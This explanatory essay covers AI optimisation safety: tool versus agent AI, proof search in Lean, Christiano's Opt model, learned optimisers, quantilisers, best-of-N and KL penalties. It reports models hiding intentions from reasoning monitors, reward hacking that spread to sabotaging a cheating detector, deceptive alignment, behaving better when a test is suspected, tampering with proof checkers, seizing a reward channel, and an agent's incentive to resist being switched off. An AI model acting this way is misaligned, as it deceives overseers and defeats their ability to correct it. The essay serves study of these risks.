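In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that very advanced AI could work like a route planner, which shows the driver a route and leaves the driving to them (quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*). Karnofsky's "tool AI" and an ordinary agent both calculate which action would score highest. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive anyone, because its instructions are to calculate and report, and neither step maximises anything in the world.

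Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds safer in English than it would in mathematics. A route is easy to show on a map, but a chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, no one can confirm that the protein will work by reading the sequence. The designers therefore need a rule for scoring explanations, and that rule can also go wrong. For instance, if it scored explanations by the user's happiness, a report that persuaded the user to take drugs might score very highly.

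Whether the tool has a reason to mislead people depends on what its score is a function of. It could score a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out, or by what will happen once people have read the report. Here are some invented figures for a tool that advises engineers on building a bridge:

| Report | Value if built | Chance the engineers build it | Expected value of showing the report |
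|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent bridge, baffling plan | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Good bridge, plain account | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Mediocre bridge, flattering account | 60 | 95% | 57 |

A maximiser using the first score picks the baffling plan, which is useless if nobody can follow it. If it uses the second, it picks the flattering account, because that score rewards persuasion. Karnofsky is right about the first kind of score, but designers who want people to use the advice will be tempted to use the second.

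In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong described where the second kind could lead. If a plan started with killing a list of named people, the users would probably stop after one or two, so it would score badly. Plans would score well if people didn't want to stop them until it was too late. Armstrong also thought that the best plan would often be a long sequence of emails and computer commands, so users would really be choosing between summaries. A bad rule for writing summaries could then do as much harm as a bad utility function. Users couldn't improve the rule by comparing summaries, because they wouldn't know what plans the summaries described. They could only test it on toy problems and check a few real plans in detail. Armstrong concluded that a tool would be slightly safer than an agent.

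One reader objected that Armstrong was assuming an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow, when people might be able to read the reasoning or use weaker AIs to monitor stronger ones. Another pointed out that most of the methods that work well are more opaque than a simple spam filter. Both had a point. Today's models often write out their reasoning in English, but when OpenAI penalised a model for suspicious reasoning in an experiment, the model learned to hide its intentions.

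Gwern objects that tools won't remain tools, because people want the job done and waiting for human approval is slow. Suppose a decision takes 90 seconds of computing and 10 seconds for a person to approve. Making the computing a thousand times faster cuts the total from 100 seconds to 10.09, about a tenfold speedup. Removing the person as well makes the process more than a thousand times faster than it was originally. Users may also stop checking carefully once they trust the tool. Gwern adds that agents can learn better than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

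Gwern was right about the direction of the market. That doesn't mean every job needs an agent, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the change. But a safety plan that requires everyone to keep approving actions by hand will be expensive to follow.

### Answers that a program can check

Users don't have to trust a summary if a program can check the answer. jacobt's *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* (2012) restricts an AI to problems of this kind, such as writing software to a formal specification. ("Oracle" is a common name for an AI that only answers questions.) Each problem comes with a program that scores answers from 0 to 1, and the optimiser receives

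answer's score − (penalty per step × number of steps)

The optimiser also tries to write better versions of itself. A new version replaces the old one if its average score on a fixed set of problems is higher, after a penalty for length. jacobt argued that this process has no foresight, because a version that sacrificed performance now to gain influence later would get a lower score, and that the user would therefore receive at worst a bad answer, not an underhanded one.

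The proposal's own example shows how useful a checker is and how easily one can go wrong. The task is to choose numbers from the list 4, 5, −3, −5, −6, 9 that add up to zero. An answer gives their positions, counting from zero. jacobt suggests positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, but those numbers add up to −2, so the scoring program would reject them. However, the program doesn't require the positions to be different. If the list contained only 9 and −3, the problem would have no solution, but the program would accept 9 with three copies of −3.

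One reader asked what would happen if the first optimiser were something like a simulated human who wanted to take over the world and knew about the experiment. It could do well on the problems while passing its ambition on to its successors. jacobt replied that the first program didn't need any aims about the outside world. That seems plausible for a simple program, but the reader doubted that a simple program could start such powerful self-improvement.

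The same discussion described how to turn the oracle into an agent. A user asks it for a model that predicts the real world, then asks for the best plan according to that model. Each request is a formal problem, and the user only has to carry out the plan. jacobt thought misuse was the biggest danger anyway, since criminals could ask the oracle to design weapons. A perfect checker doesn't prevent this, because the criminal wants the design that the oracle returns.

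### Searching for proofs

Mathematical proofs are the best case for a formal search space. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe how a small trusted program, called the kernel, checks proofs from untrusted sources. A mathematician, an AI or a random-number generator could have written the proof, and the check would be the same. For a statement T, the search is:

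- X = all texts that someone could submit as Lean proofs
- U(x) = 1 if the kernel accepts x as a proof of T, and 0 otherwise

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines a lot about how the primes are distributed. The proof has 17 million lines. If an average line had 40 characters, chosen from 100 symbols, there would be more than 10^1,000,000,000 possible texts of that length.

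This enormous space is harmless as long as V is just having a proof of T, because U and V then agree throughout it. If the kernel works correctly, every text it accepts proves T, so there is no unforeseen maximum to find. By contrast, a search over proofs written in English and scored by human referees' approval could find a wrong proof that persuades them, and a larger search would be more likely to find one.

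But the kernel may contain mistakes. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The disproof also passed an outdated version of a second checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

They have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says that one of them has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The software that compiles the checker could still have a bug, so the developers also translated the checker into another programming language. A false proof would need to exploit a flaw in each of several checkers to get past them all.

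People checked the Riemann hypothesis proof in this way. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, once several independent checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no extra assumptions.

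Checking a proof is also safer than running a program. Lean source code can run commands while the computer processes it, so in principle it could delete files. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked an exported copy of the proof, which could not run commands.

### Looking for a proof with outside help

In 2013, a commenter on *Using computers to find a cure* suggested a goal that seemed nearly as easy to formalise as a Lean proof: find a proof of theorem X, "possibly using resources from the external world". Another commenter turned this into a film plot in which an AI enslaves humanity to build more processors until the hero solves the theorem on paper and the AI stops. Someone replied that the AI wouldn't stop, because it could never be certain that the proof was correct and would keep building hardware to recheck it.

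The post's author gave a better reason to doubt the design. The easiest way to formalise the goal is to reward any state of the world in which the proof checker outputs "valid", and the obvious way to reach such a state is to tamper with the checker. A text can't do that if it just sits in a file while the kernel reads it. Adding the words about outside resources removes this guarantee, because it changes X from texts to actions, which can include tampering.

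A formal search space X also restricts only what the search returns. If the search procedure is an AI agent, it can take other actions while it looks for a proof, such as looking for flaws in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Breitner created two of the verified checkers, so he is well placed to notice, but agents have cheated on other programming tests without being asked.

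### Checking that the statement is right

A valid proof is not much use if it proves the wrong statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem seems easy to state in Lean:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any proof of it, so this mistake would only waste time. A statement that is too easy to prove is worse. Suppose someone accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true and has a very short proof. A search would find that proof, and the user might announce a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

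The Riemann hypothesis had a narrow escape of this kind. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that the first version announced for Lean said roughly:

if zeta(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2

In ordinary mathematics, zeta has no value at s = 1. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and nobody knew what value the definition gave there. If the value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false, and a search could have returned a valid "disproof" of the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the statement was right, but the official version now excludes s = 1.

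How much a person has to read depends on the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines for the Riemann hypothesis and four related statements in the same release, although their meaning also depends on Mathlib definitions that experts have already checked. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that an AI has proved in Lean, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He also notes that of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

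Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and U doesn't measure that. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Five days after the proof's release, colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Both versions have a U of 1, but the shorter one is surely better for anyone who wants to learn from it. The worst winner here is a correct proof that nobody understands, which is a much milder problem than a poisonous drug.

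### A box that finds the best program

People read and check proofs, but they usually run programs. Paul Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, studies what could go wrong by imagining a magic box called Opt. The user gives it a program U that scores strings of n bits, and it returns the best one:

Opt(U) = argmax U(x), where x is any string of n bits

Opt takes only n times as long as scoring a single n-bit string, so in effect it settles each bit of the answer in the time one evaluation takes. Trying every string would take 2^n times as long as scoring one. If n is 100 and each evaluation takes a microsecond, Opt needs a ten-thousandth of a second, while a brute-force search needs about 4 × 10^16 years.

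Opt meets the conditions in the 2013 argument well. It has no goal until someone supplies a score, and its domain is a precisely defined set of strings. Christiano shows that a user can still build a dangerous agent by calling Opt twice. The user first collects data from many sensors, including a "reward channel" that carries the number the agent should maximise.

| Call | Candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|
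| First | Programs M that model the world | How well M predicts the sensor data |
| Second | Policies π that choose actions | How much reward π gets when it interacts with M |

The user then connects π to the real world and runs it. If M is accurate and π can plan far ahead, the policy may acquire money and influence, because these help it get more reward. In his summary of the post, Rohin Shah said the most obvious problem was that the policy would try to seize control of the reward channel, much as the room machine warmed its thermometer. Both searches are entirely formal, and nothing dangerous happens until someone runs π.

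Christiano's loop needs almost no extra engineering once someone has Opt, which answers part of the author's reply to Wei Dai, that closed loops add nothing to what their parts can do. Representing the agent in its own model is still difficult, and this could make π fail in strange ways, but a policy can do a lot of damage without understanding its own hardware.

Christiano wants to know whether Opt could also produce an AI that is just as capable but stays helpful and under human control, using about the same resources. He doesn't have a solution. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that Opt can at least help with testing. If someone can write a program that recognises bad behaviour, Opt can search for an input that makes π behave badly. The user can refuse to run π if such an input exists, so in the worst case this system does nothing.

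However, writing a program that recognises bad behaviour in every situation is hard for the same reasons as building a judge that no plan can fool. Opt also can't directly find the policy with the best worst case, because scoring each policy would require calling Opt to find that policy's worst input, and Opt only accepts scores that an ordinary program can compute.

### When the winner is also a searcher

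A search over programs can return a program that runs searches of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why this might happen often. Suppose the search is for a program that gets out of mazes on a 10 by 10 grid. The grid has 180 places for an inner wall, which allows 2^180 layouts, or about 10^54. A table with a route for each layout would need more entries than there are atoms in the Earth, but a program that searches for a route fits in a few lines. If the score rewards success on many different mazes, or penalises length, the program that searches should score higher than the table.

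The winning program's search has its own score, which may differ from U, the score used to select the program. Suppose every maze in training has a green sign at the exit. A program that looks for exits and a program that looks for green signs will get the same score from U. If someone later puts a green sign in a dead end, the second program will go there and stop.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues saw this in a trained network (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Their agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right.

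Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about a program that has a different goal from the one it is being trained for and understands that people are testing it. Such a program might behave well during training so that its developers release it unchanged, then pursue its own goal. They called this "deceptive alignment". The program's training score could be perfect, so developers could not detect the deception from the score.

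A search can return programs that themselves search, and some of these have no goal of their own. In Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, the programs were designed to search for mathematical objects and had no access to anything outside the problem.

Recent work on language models somewhat supports the worry that training can select for more than the score requires. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse on unrelated tests. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of attempts, though the training score had never rewarded sabotage. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable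 prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, even though it still cheated. The researchers had set up the training to make cheating likely, so the 12% isn't an estimate for ordinary models. In Gray Swan's 2026 comparison, the best models cheated in about 1% of runs, which suggests that developers can at least make cheating rare.

Testing is harder if the program can recognise a test. A program that misbehaves only when it receives a particular 100-bit password would pass almost any test, since trying every password at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Opt would find the password using as much computation as 100 runs, if the user could recognise the bad behaviour, but real testers don't have Opt. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found a milder version of this problem. Their training reduced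 the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took hidden, unauthorised actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model was also more likely to write that it might be in a test, and it behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

Testers can do better if they can look inside the program. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

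## Can the search be limited or weakened and still be useful?

Designers who can't write a perfect score can still restrict what a search may return, or limit how hard it searches for the top candidate. A weaker search finds fewer excellent answers as well as fewer disastrous ones, so a method's value depends on how much usefulness it gives up for the safety it adds.

### Bans and approved lists

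The simplest restriction is a ban. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone tells an AI agent to fill a cauldron. They picture about four buckets of water, but the score rises with the amount of water, so the agent floods the workplace. They then forbid it to move more than 50 kg, which is enough for four ten-kilogram buckets. The agent keeps to the limit by building robots that fetch the rest. Some invented figures show why the next ban may not help either:

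| Plan | Buckets of water | Ban that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry water all day | 4,000 | Moving more than 50 kg |
| Build robots to carry it | 3,900 | Building robots |
| Run a hose from the street | 3,500 | Using a hose |
| Pay the neighbours to carry it | 2,000 | Paying people |
| Add four buckets and stop | 4 | |

Whenever the designers ban the top-scoring plan, the agent chooses the next one down. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". The agent chooses the plan they intended only once they have ruled out every bad plan that scores higher, and there could be millions. The same thing happened on a small scale when Stahlberg and Byrne banned very short translations and the top-scoring ones clustered just above the limit. Bans work well if there are few bad candidates and nobody gets hurt while the designers find them.

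With an approved list, designers specify which options the search may consider instead of trying to rule out every dangerous one. A household thermostat can only switch a heater on or off, so its designers don't need to forbid it from lighting a fire. If they forget an option, the search misses a good candidate, which is usually less harmful than finding a terrible one. They can also start with a short list and lengthen it slowly.

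An approved list also rules out good ideas that nobody expected. A list of familiar antenna shapes would have excluded NASA's antennas that look like bent paper clips, although a limit on size didn't. Approved steps can still add up to a plan that nobody approved. Ten safe commands make 10^20 different sequences of twenty, and an agent that may only fill, carry and pour a bucket can still pour 4,000 times. The designers therefore have to approve types of whole plans, such as any plan with at most four pours.

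Armstrong suggested something similar as protection against siren worlds. Suppose people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could shape the future, such as whether to buy a certain stock or support a certain charity. These lead to 2^25, or 33,554,432, possible worlds, which is so few that they are unlikely to include one built to impress the inspectors. They are much more likely to include a good world than 33 million random worlds would be, because people chose the decisions for their importance.

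His other example was a choice of which of 25 very different AIs to switch on together, on the condition that none of them is itself maximising the inspectors' approval. If one were, it would be running in half of the 33 million worlds, and it could search a far larger space than the inspectors had. So limiting the number of candidates isn't enough if some of them contain powerful searches of their own. And 33 million worlds are still too many for a person to inspect, since it would take 64 years at one a minute without breaks.

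### Accepting something good enough

A search can also stop before it finds the best candidate. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". In the discussion of siren worlds, a reader suggested that the inspectors look at random worlds and take the first one they find acceptable. Armstrong agreed that this was better than picking the favourite from a sample.

Under his own assumptions, if there are r acceptable worlds for every siren and the inspectors would approve of either, the first world they approve of is acceptable with probability r/(r + 1).

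| Acceptable worlds per siren (r) | Success if the top scorer wins, with the best sample size | Success if the first approved world wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 91% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

Taking the first acceptable world also doesn't require anyone to know r, but that world may be only just acceptable. The calculation, like Armstrong's own figures, assumes blind sampling. If the procedure that suggests candidates favours high scores, the first acceptable candidate may be close to the one a maximiser would have chosen.

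Giving the score only two values doesn't make the agent stop. Suppose U is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Water beyond that doesn't raise U, but an agent that maximises expected U is maximising the probability of success. If four buckets and a quick check give it a 99.9% chance, it can raise that to 99.99% by building a second robot in case the first one fails. A third robot might make it 99.999%, and there is always a slightly more extreme plan with a slightly higher expected score.

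Designers could instead build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan with at least, say, a 99.9% chance of success. It would have no reason to prefer flooding the room to adding four buckets, but it could still choose flooding, since that also fills the cauldron. It could also build a maximiser and give it the job. Raising the threshold can make matters worse. Kwa and colleagues note that their result about accepting any candidate above a threshold could apply to a satisficer. If the score's errors have heavy enough tails, a satisficer with a very high threshold does no better on average than a random choice.

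### Drawing from the top of a safe distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise way to hold back while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. Her "quantiliser" starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each candidate when nobody is optimising hard. D could describe what people usually do, for example. The quantiliser ranks the candidates by U, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random:

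Q(x) = D(x)/q if x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

A candidate on the boundary gets part of its share. If q is 1, the quantiliser just imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over things people might do.

The point of this design is a limit on harm. Let c(x) be any cost that U leaves out, where c is never negative. Since Q(x) is at most D(x)/q,

expected cost = sum over x of Q(x) × c(x) ≤ (1/q) × [sum over x of D(x) × c(x)]

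The sum in brackets is the expected cost of drawing from D. So a quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, however wrong U is, and the designers don't need to know c. If people cause some disaster once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000.

Here is how this might work for the cauldron, with invented figures for what people do:

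| Result | People | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the water spills | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four buckets | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five buckets, up to the brim | 9.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| A flooded workplace | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 gets a fuller cauldron almost every time. Reducing it again to 0.01 makes a flood ten times as likely and gains nothing, since five buckets was already the best ordinary result.

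Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected U with the same protection. If the hidden cost could fall on any single candidate, a rule must never choose a candidate more than 1/q times as often as people do to keep that cost within 1/q times the base cost. The quantiliser chooses the highest-scoring candidates as often as this limit allows.

The proof requires that U's errors be mainly overestimates of how good a plan is. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails if the things U leaves out can be extremely good as well as extremely bad. People's average results might look fine only because some of their plans are excellent but score poorly on U, and the quantiliser discards those plans.

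A bound on each decision also gives weak protection over many decisions. A one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, taken 10,000 times, leads to disaster 63% of the time. The risk can be even greater if the decisions work together. An agent that chooses ten steps in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10^10 times as likely as people would. For example, each day's trades on a stock market could look ordinary but together cause a crash. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Applying q once to the whole sequence means no sequence can become more than ten times as likely, but the quantiliser then has to compare complete plans, which soon becomes impractical.

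The most serious objection is Turner's question about where the base distribution comes from and how anyone would choose q. Suppose every sequence of actions is equally likely and one in 10^30 produces a lot of diamonds. Then q has to be about 10^-30, and a bound of 10^30 times the base distribution's expected harm is worthless. If the base distribution is human behaviour, the bound is informative, but q = 0.01 gives roughly what a person achieves in the best of a hundred attempts. That may be very useful, but it isn't enough to cure a disease that nobody has been able to cure.

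Human behaviour isn't always safe to copy, either. MIRI argues that a quantiliser, unlike a satisficer, can avoid handing its job to a maximiser, because doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. That seems right if the base distribution describes people filling cauldrons, but less so if it describes programmers, who launch optimisation programs every day.

Carey tested the idea on three computer games, with recordings of human play as the base distribution. Each agent received a misleading score:

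| Game | What the agent's score measured | What the full maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go to the finish |
| Hopper, a robot that should move forwards | How far the robot leaned forwards | Leaned until it fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points, with no penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

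The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three games, but simply imitating the human players did slightly better than quantilising in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the theorem. Carey's agents learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recordings and only approximated Q, which may partly explain these results. On this evidence, quantilising is a good way to avoid the worst results of a bad score, but it does not yet reliably outperform people.

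### Picking among answers a model would give anyway

Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit. The system can return an answer x only if x is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N × P(x), where P(x) is the model's probability of writing x. If the model would write an answer one time in a million, best-of-100 returns it at most one time in 10,000, which is the same bound as for a quantiliser with q = 0.01. In Sriraman and Block's analysis, the possible damage from a reward model's mistakes therefore grows in proportion to N.

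Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N answers and pick at random from the best N/M. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, the system picks one of the top 100. This is effectively a quantiliser with q = 1/M, and drawing more samples no longer increases the risk. They still expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice, because the two perform about equally well when developers choose N carefully. They make the same point about an earlier remedy, a penalty on answers that the model was unlikely to write, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). The penalty has attractive guarantees, but in practice well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better or needed fewer samples.

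A developer can also penalise only the answers on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. It predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its error from the score:

cautious score = U(x) − λ × (prediction error on x)

They tried this on a small language model, with N up to 512. The figures show the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512:

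| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, although the network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. On the two harder tests, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer (last column). So part of the penalty's benefit probably came from relying less on a poor reward model, and the gain might be smaller with a better one.

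Neither approach shows how large N can safely be for a particular reward model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes testing this on a set of answers whose true quality is known. If quality stops rising with score near the top of the ranking, increasing N will start to favour answers that the reward model scores too highly.

### Penalties for moving away from a base model

Training can change a model's answers much more than picking among samples does. To limit this, developers often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model π and the original model π₀:

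average U − β × KL, where KL = sum over x of π(x) × ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original. But Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward's errors have heavy tails, then for any β a model can get an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers are no better than before.

It can do this by very rarely giving a hugely overrated answer. Suppose the reward model overrates one in every t of the trained model's answers by at least t points. This adds at least about a point to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the original model depends on how often the original model gave such answers. In the heavy-tailed column below, that probability is 1/t³. In the light-tailed column, the reward model's errors follow a standard normal distribution.

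| t | KL, heavy-tailed errors | KL, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 500 |

If the errors in the score have heavy tails, favouring the most extreme answers raises the score with the least penalty per point, but if the tails are light, the penalty for favouring such answers soon outweighs the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes V rise without limit.

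The heavy-tailed column also shows how a KL penalty differs from a quantiliser. At t = 1,000, training has made the overrated answers a million times as likely, but the penalty is only 0.01 because they are still rare. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 never makes any answer more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, which limits how often it can return a rare disaster. It can still return useless answers if the errors have heavy tails.

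The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. The trick wouldn't have been worthwhile against the reward model that Kwa and colleagues attacked directly. Giving their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have added 0.03 points to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. They suggest capping the reward to prevent the problem, but a cap can also do harm. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

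### Designing molecules from a learned score

Biologists who design proteins with a learned score face the same choice between a safer search and a wider one, and they can test the chosen protein in a laboratory. Because measuring a real protein can take days or weeks, they often train a model, called a surrogate, on proteins they have already measured, and search for the sequence with the highest predicted value. The surrogate is least reliable on sequences far from its training data, and a strong search tends to pick those sequences.

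One remedy is to train the surrogate to be pessimistic. The method in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) repeatedly searches for inputs that the surrogate probably overrates, then trains it to give them lower values. Another is to subtract the surrogate's uncertainty from its prediction:

cautious score = ρ × (predicted value) − (uncertainty)

When ρ = 1, a familiar design with a prediction of 5 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 4, while an unfamiliar one with a prediction of 8 and an uncertainty of 6 scores 2.

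*Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design* (Takizawa, Mori and colleagues, 2025) tested the second method on real antibodies. The researchers made the top 48 designs from a search with the penalty and the top 48 from a search without it. Cells produced so little of the unpenalised antibodies that the researchers couldn't measure how well they bound to their target. Cells produced nearly all the penalised ones, and five bound more strongly than any antibody in the training data. The surrogate predicted only binding, not whether a cell could make the protein. The penalty made up for this because cells could usually make antibodies similar to those in the training data.

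The drawback is that the search stays close to what biologists already know. In a computer test on a fluorescent protein, the surrogate learned from variants with one or two changes, and none of the top 128 penalised designs had more than four changes. A second model's brightness estimates showed no significant difference between the penalised and unpenalised designs. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review, warns that many benchmarks in this field use learned models or simulations to grade designs, which makes the results less convincing. The antibody experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers measured real proteins, although it covers only one target.

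Besides staying close to the data, a search can use a second signal. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) argues that uncertainty alone doesn't show where it is safe to look further, because many unfamiliar sequences are biologically impossible. It adds a second model, trained on large collections of biological sequences, to guide the search towards plausible ones. *Optimizing protein design through uncertainty-weighted steering of protein language models* reports its best results from discarding highly uncertain samples while also using a more stable second signal. Without that signal, discarding those samples worked about as well as giving them less weight.

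Another approach is to let a surrogate model propose any candidate, but to count a candidate as good only after a real test. Ma and Zhao (2026) take this approach in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* because they prove that a surrogate can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still pick the worst candidate.

They also recommend testing a surrogate the way people will use it. Suppose it badly overrates one candidate in 10,000. A test on a few hundred random candidates would probably miss this, but a search that picks the best of 1,000 could choose an overrated candidate up to 10% of the time. Ma and Zhao instead repeat the search many times and measure only the winners. On design problems where they already knew every answer, 120 such checks predicted the quality of later searches much better than average accuracy did. For a project that needed 100 designs, the method cut the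 number of real tests by a factor of 14, even counting those needed to train and check the surrogate.

These problems involved choosing settings and architectures for neural networks, so the savings could be different for molecules. The checks also have to be repeated when the surrogate or the kind of candidate changes. Most importantly, the winning candidate has to be safe to test even if it turns out to be bad. A failed antibody in a dish does no harm, but nobody can try a plan for the whole world, measure how well it turns out, and then choose another.

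### Aiming at a target value

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues want to give up maximising altogether. Their "aspiration-based" agents try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. A satisficer that needs at least four buckets would accept 4,000, whereas an agent with a target of four would aim for an average of exactly four.

The main example is an agent shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Public transport gets it there before closing time only two times in three. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two.

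| Action | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 3 apples and the agent takes public transport. The target is halfway between 2 and 4, the lowest and highest averages possible by public transport, so if the agent reaches the market, it aims halfway between 3 and 6. It tosses a coin to decide between one pack and two, which gives 4.5 apples on average. Since it arrives two-thirds of the time, the overall average is 3. If the target were 1, no single action would meet it, but the agent could walk and buy one pack a third of the time and otherwise stay at home. Heitzig and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model can meet any target between the lowest and highest possible averages.

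Hitting an average isn't enough to make an agent safe. An agent could average four buckets by pouring 4,000 once in every thousand attempts and none the rest of the time. Heitzig and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore have the agent use less extreme actions.

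A target mainly helps by giving designers more choice. Usually only a few policies maximise a score, but a great many hit a given average, so designers can pick one whose results also vary little or that changes little in the world. However, these extra criteria provide most of the safety, and they can leave things out just as any other score can. The agent also needs a hand-written decision rule. Heitzig and colleagues deliberately exclude systems that learn how to make decisions through training, which rules out today's language models. A modest target doesn't remove every conflict with people either, since an agent that has poured three of its four buckets still has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.
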